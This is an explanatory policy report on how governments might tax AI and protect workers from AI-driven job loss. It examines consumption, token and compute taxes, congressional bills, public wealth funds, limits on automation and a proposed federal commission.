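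A *capital gains tax* applies to the profit from selling an asset such as shares. It falls mainly on wealthy people and gives them a reason not to sell. In the United States, a founder whose shares have risen by $1 billion owes no tax on that gain until she sells them. She can borrow against them to buy a house, and if she keeps them until she dies, her heirs will not owe the tax on that gain either. OpenAI has suggested that governments raise taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

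A *consumption tax* is a tax on what households spend, such as the value-added tax (VAT) in European countries or the sales tax in most American states. People who live on wealth pay it, as do people who live on wages. Korinek and Lockwood show that a 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-off 20 percent tax on existing wealth. In both cases, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods.

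A consumption tax with a constant rate does not discourage saving, because people pay it whether they spend the money now or in twenty years. But it discourages paid work and encourages people to do for themselves what they would otherwise buy. A family might wash dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Some shops would avoid the tax by taking cash and not recording the sale.

Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of that income. A government can offset this by paying everyone an equal amount. With a 25 percent tax, a person who buys $20,000 worth of goods pays $5,000 in tax, and one who buys $200,000 worth pays $50,000. If each receives $10,000 back, the first ends up $5,000 better off and the government keeps $35,000. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current federal,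 state and local taxes in the United States.

A *tax on company profits* falls first on shareholders, though workers and customers bear some of it if companies invest less. Companies can avoid it by moving profits to low-tax countries, or legally reduce it by deducting the cost of data centres immediately. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. He cites an estimate that Microsoft, which makes large profits, has an effective federal tax rate of 2.4 percent, compared with the official 21 percent.

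Korinek and Lockwood would distinguish between two parts of a company's profit. The *normal return* is what investors need to make a project worth funding, and anything above it is *rent*. Suppose investors put $100 million into a data centre and need $8 million a year, but the data centre earns $30 million because it has few competitors. The government could take half of the $22 million of rent and investors would still fund the project. If the data centre earned only $8 million, investors would respond to any tax on that profit by putting their money elsewhere.

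Officials would find it hard to tell excess profit from the return investors need for taking risks. If ten AI start-ups each spend $100 million and nine fail, the survivor's huge profit may be no more than investors needed to expect before backing all ten. A heavy tax on that profit would discourage investment in the next ten.

The other three taxes apply to AI itself. A *revenue tax* takes a percentage of a company's AI sales, so it raises money even from unprofitable companies. A laboratory with sales of $10 billion and costs of $12 billion would owe no tax on profits, but it would owe $300 million under a 3 percent revenue tax. It would probably pass much of this on to customers through higher prices, which would discourage them from using AI. A company that sold AI as part of an office software package could reduce its tax by attributing most of the price to the other software.

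A *token tax* is a tax on AI use, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Providers would probably pass much of it on to users, including those whose use of AI threatens nobody's job. Providers could also reduce the tax by redesigning their systems so that each token held more text. Large firms could avoid it by running a downloadable model on their own computers, unless the law made them report their use.

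Legislators would also have to choose between taxing a fixed amount per token and taxing a percentage of the price. If a million tokens cost $10, a tax of 20 cents is 2 percent. If the price falls to $1, a fixed 20-cent tax becomes 20 percent of the price, while a 2 percent tax brings in 2 cents. Token use would then have to grow tenfold for the percentage tax to raise as much as before.

A *compute tax* applies to the computing hardware or processing power that AI uses. Data centre owners would pay it and pass some of it on, but they could avoid it by building abroad. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) argues that it would slow productivity growth and do little to protect workers or tax revenue. Simon Johnson, who signed the letter, is more favourable, calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).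 Both expect the tax to slow the use of AI, but Johnson sees that as a possible benefit.

### Which taxes suit which stage

Korinek and Lockwood's recommendations depend on how far AI has developed. In an early stage, machines replace much human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In a later, hypothetical stage, AI systems also use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, such as building more data centres and power plants.

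| What the government taxes | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Less and less important | Irrelevant |
| Consumption | Main source of revenue | Largely irrelevant |
| Tokens | Only when consumers buy AI services | No longer a main source |
| Computing hardware | Only if consumption taxes can't raise enough | Important |
| Normal return on capital | Supporting role | Main source of revenue |
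| Rents | Tax heavily where officials can identify them | Tax heavily where officials can identify them |

In the early stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax a person's chatbot subscription but not a factory's use of the same system. Taxes on business use build up along a chain of suppliers. A law firm that pays a tax on AI tokens charges its clients more, and a client such as a builder then raises the price of houses. The tax would also push firms towards less productive methods. They compare taxing AI hardware now to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

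In the later stage, taxes on human spending would miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood liken this to harvesting from a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year. If AI systems' capital grew from $100 billion to $120 billion, the government would take $4.8 billion and leave $115.2 billion to keep growing. A 50 percent tax would bring in $60 billion in the first year but leave only $60 billion to grow.

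The best rate in this model depends on how much people value having things now rather than later, not on how productive the AI is. In a variation where people are less willing to wait for their share of rapid growth, the rate rises to about 11 percent. These figures rest on the extreme assumption that AI systems own all the capital, and they are no guide to taxing a company like OpenAI today.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice for the early stage is more practical. They want governments to improve the collection of consumption taxes now, before they need to rely on them, though the United States has no federal VAT to build on. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible shift to consumption taxes to the arrival of the modern income tax and the welfare state, parts of which came later than they should have. But the shift could be less drastic than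 that, since Korinek and Lockwood note, with Weinzierl's help, that existing income taxes already resemble consumption taxes where they exempt retirement savings.

Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes only as a source of revenue and leave aside taxes meant to change which technologies firms choose. The main proposals in Congress have both aims, which partly explains why they look so different from Korinek and Lockwood's advice.

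### Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. It would create three taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). These would apply to revenue from digital advertising, mainly that of companies such as Google and Meta, to AI use, and to the "excess profits" of AI companies. An AI company that made a loss would not owe the excess-profits tax but would still owe the tax on use.

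*Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership* describes Senator Mark Kelly's earlier plan, from 2025, which also suggested a charge for large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land. The three taxes in the bill do not include that charge.

The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, overseen by a council of AI experts including people from labour, higher education and workforce development. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time, so the programmes could begin before the new taxes had raised much. Under the 2025 plan, the fund would have been separate from the normal appropriations process, so Congress would not have had to approve its spending each year.

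The fund would pay for three main kinds of support:

- paid service jobs that lead to careers relying on human judgement, trust or physical presence
- programmes for entrepreneurs and small businesses
- unemployment benefits of at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks

The benefits alone could use up the initial $30 billion. For a worker who earned $1,000 a week in a state that now pays half, the increase would be $250 a week, or $6,500 over 26 weeks. At that rate, the money would cover about 4.6 million workers. Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise each year, so it is unclear how long the fund could sustain this spending.

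The tax on AI use also has a technical problem. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the bill sets a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. File size is a poor measure of the work that went into a file. A 5,000-word contract takes up about 30 kilobytes, or three units, while a short video clip of 50 megabytes would count as about 5,000 units. If the tax applied to output, a studio could owe far more for one clip than a law firm owed for a contract that replaced a week of a junior lawyer's work. Companies could also cut their tax by compressing files.

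The tax on excess profits is the best of the three by Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, provided officials can identify the excess. The advertising tax would fall largely on businesses that buy advertisements. The tax on AI use would have the same problem unless it exempted business customers, but the exemption would remove most of its power to slow automation, if that is one of Kelly's aims.

In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Gina Raimondo, who signed the letter, applauds Kelly for the bill and says legislators must "begin to act now". She does not mention the taxes, but Gene Sperling, a former director of the National Economic Council, calls the revenue proposals "admirably detailed", though the 10-kilobyte unit seems too detailed.

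### Representative Casar's token tax

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to tax AI to slow job losses and pay for public jobs, modelled on those of the Works Progress Administration in the 1930s. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he proposes taxing AI providers on both tokens and computing power, so that they can't avoid the tax by changing how they count tokens. This has an advantage over a profits tax because it would raise money even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies made a profit.

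Casar would tax AI used by big corporations at a higher rate than AI used by individuals, while Korinek and Lockwood would exempt the corporations. Casar accepts that his tax may slow adoption and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt.

He would also adjust the rate to raise whatever the jobs programme needed. A similar House bill, H.R. 10044, would start at about 2 percent for tokens or 3 percent for transactions and raise the rates if unemployment rose, according to PolicyRisk. This would provide more money when more people needed work. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and firms would then face a higher tax on AI for reasons unrelated to AI.

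### Why capital accounts are slow

A government can tax the income that owners receive from capital, or it can give people some of the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood discuss *universal basic capital*, under which everyone would own shares in AI companies. One way to do this is through capital accounts that the state opens or funds.

The United States already has accounts of this kind for children, with a federal deposit of $1,000 for those born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to make the programme permanent and extend it, first to young adults entering the workforce and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain, move house or earn a qualification.

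With no further deposits, an account's value after t years is the deposit × (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return. The table shows results for yearly returns of 5 percent and 10 percent after inflation, with 10 percent representing a long boom. The last column compares the account with the wages of someone who earned $50,000 a year.

| Deposit and yearly return | After 5 years | After 20 years | Weeks of wages covered, after 5 and 20 years |
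|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 at 5% | $1,276 | $2,653 | 1 and 3 |
| $1,000 at 10% | $1,611 | $6,727 | 2 and 7 |
| $10,000 at 5% | $12,763 | $26,533 | 13 and 28 |
| $10,000 at 10% | $16,105 | $67,275 | 17 and 70 |

A person who lost her job in 2031 could live on the $1,000 account for a week or two. Even after twenty years, it would be too small to replace a lost income unless the owner or the government kept adding to it. A $10,000 deposit would help much more, but giving one to every American adult would cost about $2.7 trillion. A government that expected large job losses within five years would do better to spend limited money on benefits.

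Korinek and Lockwood see shares in AI companies as insurance, because the shares would be worth most if AI made its owners very rich. But the insurance could fail if competition kept AI prices low. Banks and retailers that used AI might then make most of the profit, and a clerk who lost her job could also lose money on her AI shares. An account invested across the whole stock market would be safer.

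### Public wealth funds

In a *public wealth fund*, the state owns the investments on everyone's behalf and can pay each person a dividend. The usual American example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, built from oil revenue. It holds over $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. People can't withdraw the fund's capital in an emergency, as they could from their own accounts, so it remains for the next generation.

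A government can build a fund by buying shares. Korinek and Lockwood like this approach because it doesn't distort investment the way a tax on normal returns does. They also mention *windfall clauses*, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptionally large gains. These need no new tax, but they are voluntary, so the companies with the most to share could decline to sign.

However, buying shares is slow. A fund that bought $50 billion of shares a year and earned 5 percent annually would hold about $276 billion after five years. If it paid out 5 percent of that, each of about 340 million Americans would receive about $41 a year.

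Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposes a much faster method. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales give half of their equity to a fund as a one-time tax. The fund would hold voting shares, Roll Call reports. Seven commissioners would run it, and it would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly in direct payments to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*.

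Sanders's fund would be large from the start, but giving every American $1,000 a year, to match Alaska's payment, would cost $340 billion a year. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value annually, it would need to hold $6.8 trillion, so the AI businesses it half owned would have to be worth $13.6 trillion. If those businesses paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell some shares each year to pay the public.

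In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, a one-time tax on existing capital does little harm to investment if nobody expects it, because the investment has already happened. They still think such a tax is impractical because it resembles expropriation and investors would fear another one. Sanders's bill would add to that fear because it also applies to new companies once they reach $200 million in sales. A founder who expected to lose half of her company's equity at that point might keep sales lower or start the company abroad.

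President Donald Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI, but Sanders's proposal goes much further, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The Cato Institute quotes Trump as wanting AI companies to "give something back to the public", which could mean shares, a tax or a donation. Trump and Sanders could agree that the public deserves a share of AI's profits and still disagree about whether it should be 1 percent or 50, and whether the companies could refuse. Platformer overstated the agreement in July when it reported "bipartisan support for a sovereign wealth fund paid for by AI companies." In late September, neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor from either party.

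## Guardrails and new public institutions

The letter doesn't define "guardrails" or "institutions", but research groups, state legislators, members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed practical versions of both. Some guardrails could prevent or delay displacement, while taxes and benefits mostly deal with it after it happens.

### Work that only people may do

Brookings uses "brakes" to mean measures that slow automation without discouraging firms from using AI in other ways. Under such a measure, a hospital could give its nurses an AI system that drafts their notes but could not replace the nurses with it.

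In 2025, Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Legislators in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania have introduced similar bills, and bills in other states would protect media workers, schoolteachers and truck drivers.

Other states reserve only certain decisions for humans. California passed a "human-in-the-loop" law in 2024, and Republican and Democratic states have since adopted versions of it. These laws require human judgement when an algorithm helps make a sensitive decision, such as whether a health insurer will pay for a treatment.

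A human-in-the-loop law may protect patients while saving few jobs. Suppose an insurer employs 100 people who each decide 20 claims a day. If AI prepares the cases so well that one person can approve 200 a day, the insurer needs only ten people, even though a human still makes every decision. Brookings adds that relatively few people have ever made decisions about parole, child welfare and the like, so protecting those decisions cannot preserve work on a large scale.

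Reserving an occupation for people protects more jobs but may raise prices for customers. It works much like professional licensing. Anthropic cites evidence that licensing requirements reduce employment and raise prices without making people better off overall, and it wants states to make licensed jobs easier to enter. Illinois has a better reason than most for its ban on AI therapists, since bad advice could be dangerous. But that reason would be weaker if AI became safer than the average therapist, and legislators who still wanted the ban would have to defend it as job protection.

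### Retraining rights and bargaining

New Jersey's retraining bills would instead let employers automate jobs but give the affected workers a right to training. The value of that right depends on who pays for the training and whether wages continue during it, since a claims handler with a mortgage would struggle to take a sixteen-week course without pay.

Workers could also negotiate limits on AI themselves. In the best-known case, Hollywood screenwriters went on a long strike in 2023 and won an agreement that protects their work as studios adopt AI. Few American workers could do the same, because few belong to unions. Brookings reports that union membership is just under 6 percent among private-sector employees, and lowest among the workers most exposed to AI.

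The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, a joint project with three other organisations, starts with labour law. It calls on Congress to clarify that workers may bargain over AI and to pass the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would make it easier to form unions. It also suggests considering sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry.

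The institute and its partners also want employers to disclose how they use automated systems to monitor and judge staff. They want Congress to ban employers from using AI to fire or discipline anyone without human involvement, and they want workers to have a chance to correct faulty data first. For example, if the software rated a warehouse worker as slow, she could explain that her scanner had been broken. These protections would make dismissals fairer, but they would not stop an employer from replacing the whole warehouse staff with robots.

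In Britain, the think tank IPPR (2026) proposes a legal duty for employers to inform and consult workers and unions about AI at work. Half of the workers it surveyed said they had no say in decisions about its use. Employers would have to hear workers' views but could still go ahead as planned.

### Slowing every firm at once

Anthropic would support rules on how fast AI displaces workers if unemployment were near 10 percent, and it wants any such rules to cover every firm. For example, suppose two insurers each spend $100 million a year, including $40 million on claims staff whom AI could replace for $10 million. If one dismisses its staff at once and the other spreads the dismissals over four years, the first can cut its prices by up to 30 percent and take its rival's customers. The slower insurer's staff may then lose their jobs anyway. If a law makes both insurers wait, neither gains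 an advantage.

Sectoral bargaining could have the same effect, since one agreement would cover every firm in the industry. Either method would be hard to apply to new companies. A start-up that used AI from its first day would have no claims staff to dismiss, so a limit on dismissals would not affect it. To cover such a company, the government would also have to restrict the use of AI, a much bigger intervention. Foreign companies would also be hard to reach in trades such as programming, where customers can easily buy from abroad.

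By the time unemployment reached the 10 percent threshold, much of the displacement would already have happened, and a government without rules already drafted would be writing them in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic also sells the technology whose use the rules would slow, and supporting them only at a distant threshold costs it nothing today.

### The case against slowing down

The main drawback of slower adoption is lost output. In an answer published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British government estimates that AI adoption and investment in data could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. That would be worth £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion for adoption. The government calls these figures "hugely uncertain". They are far below the £400 billion in its earlier AI plan, a figure from a report that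 Google commissioned.

If restrictions on automation cost Britain a tenth of the central estimate, it would lose £12 billion in 2030. That would be enough to pay 600,000 displaced workers £20,000 each. An opponent of slowing down can therefore argue that the government should let firms automate and then compensate the people who lose out. This is a good argument if the government collects the money and pays it out.

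Basharzad replied directly to the letter in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, published on the website of the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. He notes that people have long feared new technology. Fears about earlier machines were often exaggerated, since the machines did not put most people permanently out of work, but people alive at the time could still suffer. Paul Nowak, who leads Britain's Trades Union Congress, points out in IPPR's press release that wages stagnated for fifty years during the Industrial Revolution while profits soared.

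With unemployment low, the case against slowing AI adoption is stronger than the case for it. It would be weaker if workers lost their jobs faster than governments could pay them benefits, because a delay would then give benefit offices time to catch up.

### What companies have promised

The letter calls on "technology leaders" to act, but Anthropic's advice is mostly for the companies that adopt AI. Anthropic suggests that they train staff as part of introducing AI, retrain and redeploy people as their roles change, and redesign junior jobs around the technology. It also suggests that they decide in advance how to use the time AI frees, so that they don't cut jobs by default.

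For example, if AI saves each of an accounting firm's 20 employees ten hours a week, the firm gains 200 hours, or the work of five full-time people. A manager with no plan for that time might lay off five people in the next bad quarter, while one who had already decided to sell monthly financial advice to small businesses would have work for them. But the plan works only if enough businesses want the advice, and the manager can abandon it at any time.

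The AI developer Anthropic says it gives business customers training and tools to track their staff's progress with AI. It also supports requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their systems and what happens to workers. This requirement would be enforceable only if legislators enacted it.

No company appears to have made a legally binding commitment on jobs since the letter came out. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI vendors pledged to regulate themselves, but the accord has no legal force and names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Chowdhury's *No layoffs in 101 years* (2026) describes how Torani, an American company that has never laid off an employee, is adopting AI. Torani's record does not give its staff a promise they could enforce in court.

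The largest voluntary effort, RAISE US, began in June, before the letter. Gina Raimondo founded the non-profit with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, and it started with more than $500 million for new kinds of education and training. It is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America among its main partners. The money could help many people find new work, but partners can still cut jobs.

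Governments can get firmer commitments by attaching conditions to public money. Britain is trying a mild version with its "Data Centre Covenant", under which it expects data centres that receive government help to create jobs and offer young people paid apprenticeships. UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), a minister's answer of 16 November, describes the policy. The covenant would be stronger if data centres had to repay the help when they failed to provide the apprenticeships.

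### A unit to watch for trouble

Anthropic's proposed government unit would be the simplest new institution to set up. It would track AI's spread through the economy sector by sector, test whether public systems could absorb a shock, and identify the early signs that should lead to a policy response. Anthropic compares it to the Council of Economic Advisers, a small body that advises the president. Congress created the council in 1946, when many people feared that mass unemployment would return after the war.

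The testing could resemble the stress tests regulators use to check whether banks would survive a crash. Suppose a state's unemployment office can process 10,000 claims a week and normally receives 6,000. The unit could ask what would happen if 30,000 people claimed every week for eight weeks. The backlog would reach 160,000, and someone who applied at the end of the eighth week would wait about 16 weeks for a decision. Even after claims returned to normal, the office would need 40 weeks to catch up. A state that saw this result in advance could buy new software or train temporary staff.

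The unit could only advise, so a state could ignore its warnings. Its independence would also matter. In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report. Congress could reduce the risk of similar interference by giving the unit's leaders fixed terms and requiring them to publish their findings.

Britain has the closest existing equivalent, the AI Economics Institute, which is a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the science department. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), is to build the evidence and analytical capability needed to understand AI's economic effects. Simon Johnson, who signed the letter, chairs the institute. The government announced it five weeks before the letter appeared.

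More than 30 large companies, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to tell the institute how they use AI at work, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Under the government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), they will share aggregated data. This should show which tasks firms are giving to AI, but totals across many firms would not show whether the heaviest adopters had stopped hiring.

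### The commission bill

The main bill in Congress to create a new body on AI and the economy also predates the letter. Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced it in March 2026. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Sara Jacobs introduced a House version in April, MeriTalk reported.

The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* would create a temporary commission with ten voting members. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each appoint three, and the minority leader in each chamber would appoint two. Each of the four leaders would have to choose one member of Congress. The other six members would be experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation; the Act does not list labour economics. The deputy secretaries of education, labor, commerce and the Treasury would take part without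 a vote.

Nobody with a personal or financial interest in the commission's duties could serve as an appointed member. This might rule out people who own shares in AI companies, including some who know the technology best. The commission could still compel them to testify, because its two co-chairs, one from each party, could issue subpoenas.

| Step | Deadline | If the bill became law on 1 April 2027 |
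|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | 45 days after enactment | 16 May 2027 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 31 May 2027 |
| Interim report | 7 months after enactment | 1 November 2027 |
| Final report with recommendations | 13 months after enactment | 1 May 2028 |
| Four departments' assessments | 60 days after the final report | 30 June 2028 |
| End of the commission | 120 days after the final report | Late August 2028 |

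The interim report would estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of about 1,000 detailed industries. Nobody can do this accurately in seven months, given that economists still disagree about what AI has done to young workers. The bill sensibly makes the commission state how confident it is in the estimates.

The final report would recommend laws on education, retraining, unemployment insurance, taxes and competitiveness. The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations but requires approval from only a majority of the members voting. If one party led both chambers, its leaders would appoint six of the ten voting members, enough to approve a report without support from the other party.

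Neither version appears to have left committee. LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the House version went to five committees, any of which could delay it.

### Would this avoid improvising?

Korinek warned against improvising both "strategy and institutions" during the transformation. A commission could help with strategy. If it drafted a law extending unemployment benefits, with the trigger and amounts specified, Congress could pass it quickly in a crisis. This is what Watney means by having well-vetted ideas ready, down to the legislative language.

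A commission would do much less for institutions. Watney describes institutions as durable systems with people, authority and a memory of past decisions, but this commission would close in August 2028 if the bill passed next April. AI could change a lot in the months after the commission's final report, and nobody would have the job of revising its recommendations. Congress would receive the recommendations in a presidential election year and might not act until 2029. If Korinek is right that societies may have only a few years, that would leave little or no time to build new institutions.

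The bill would meet Korinek's standard better if Congress combined it with Anthropic's proposed unit. The commission could draft the laws, and the unit could keep checking whether they still suited the economy.

Congress can also get advice from a private body, the *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, hosted by the Urban Institute and the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Raimondo and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, lead the commission, which plans to produce practical guides for several possible futures within a year.

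Another private group, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, published 19 recommendations in December. It wants government, industry and others to design or carry them out within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*. New York's governor also has a commission. A federal commission might mainly collect existing ideas, with the advantage that four sitting members of Congress would have helped choose them.

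### The next Congress

Like the other federal bills, the commission bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Senator Wyden is likely to become chair of the Finance Committee and could bring his unemployment benefits bill to a vote there. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any of them.

The commission and the bills to collect better data on AI and jobs have a better chance than most proposals because they have Republican sponsors and would cost little. Wyden's bill would cost more and impose new standards on the states, so it may need a recession to attract Republican votes.

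The tax proposals have poorer prospects. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) has the support of the president of the Teamsters union and of McEntarfer, the dismissed statistics chief. Democrats could try to pass the bill's taxes with a simple Senate majority through budget reconciliation, but would still need Trump's signature.

In August, Representative Greg Casar introduced a House bill with Jacobs and another Democrat, Valerie Foushee (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). If AI caused mass unemployment, the bill's tax on AI tokens would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Congress is unlikely to pass it while unemployment is low. The PRO Act is also unlikely to become law. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the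 Senate never did.

Congress could also remove guardrails. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at stopping states from regulating AI, and his administration has proposed a national framework that would restrict states further. More than 40 organisations, mostly unions and advocacy groups, asked Congress to set minimum worker protections that states could exceed (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). If Congress set a maximum instead, it could override laws like the one in Illinois.

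### Governments outside the United States

No government outside the United States appears to have responded formally to the letter. Britain is doing some of what the signatories ask, but mostly under plans made before the letter came out. In July, the same month as the letter, it launched an AI taskforce to lead its overall AI strategy. The autumn budget gave the AI Economics Institute £23 million.

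The minister did not mention the letter in his answer of 16 November. He told Parliament there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", but said the government was watching for future effects, including on entry-level jobs. The measures he listed include free AI training for every adult, with a target of 10 million workers by 2030, and work placements for young people. He did not mention a duty to consult workers or any limit on automation.
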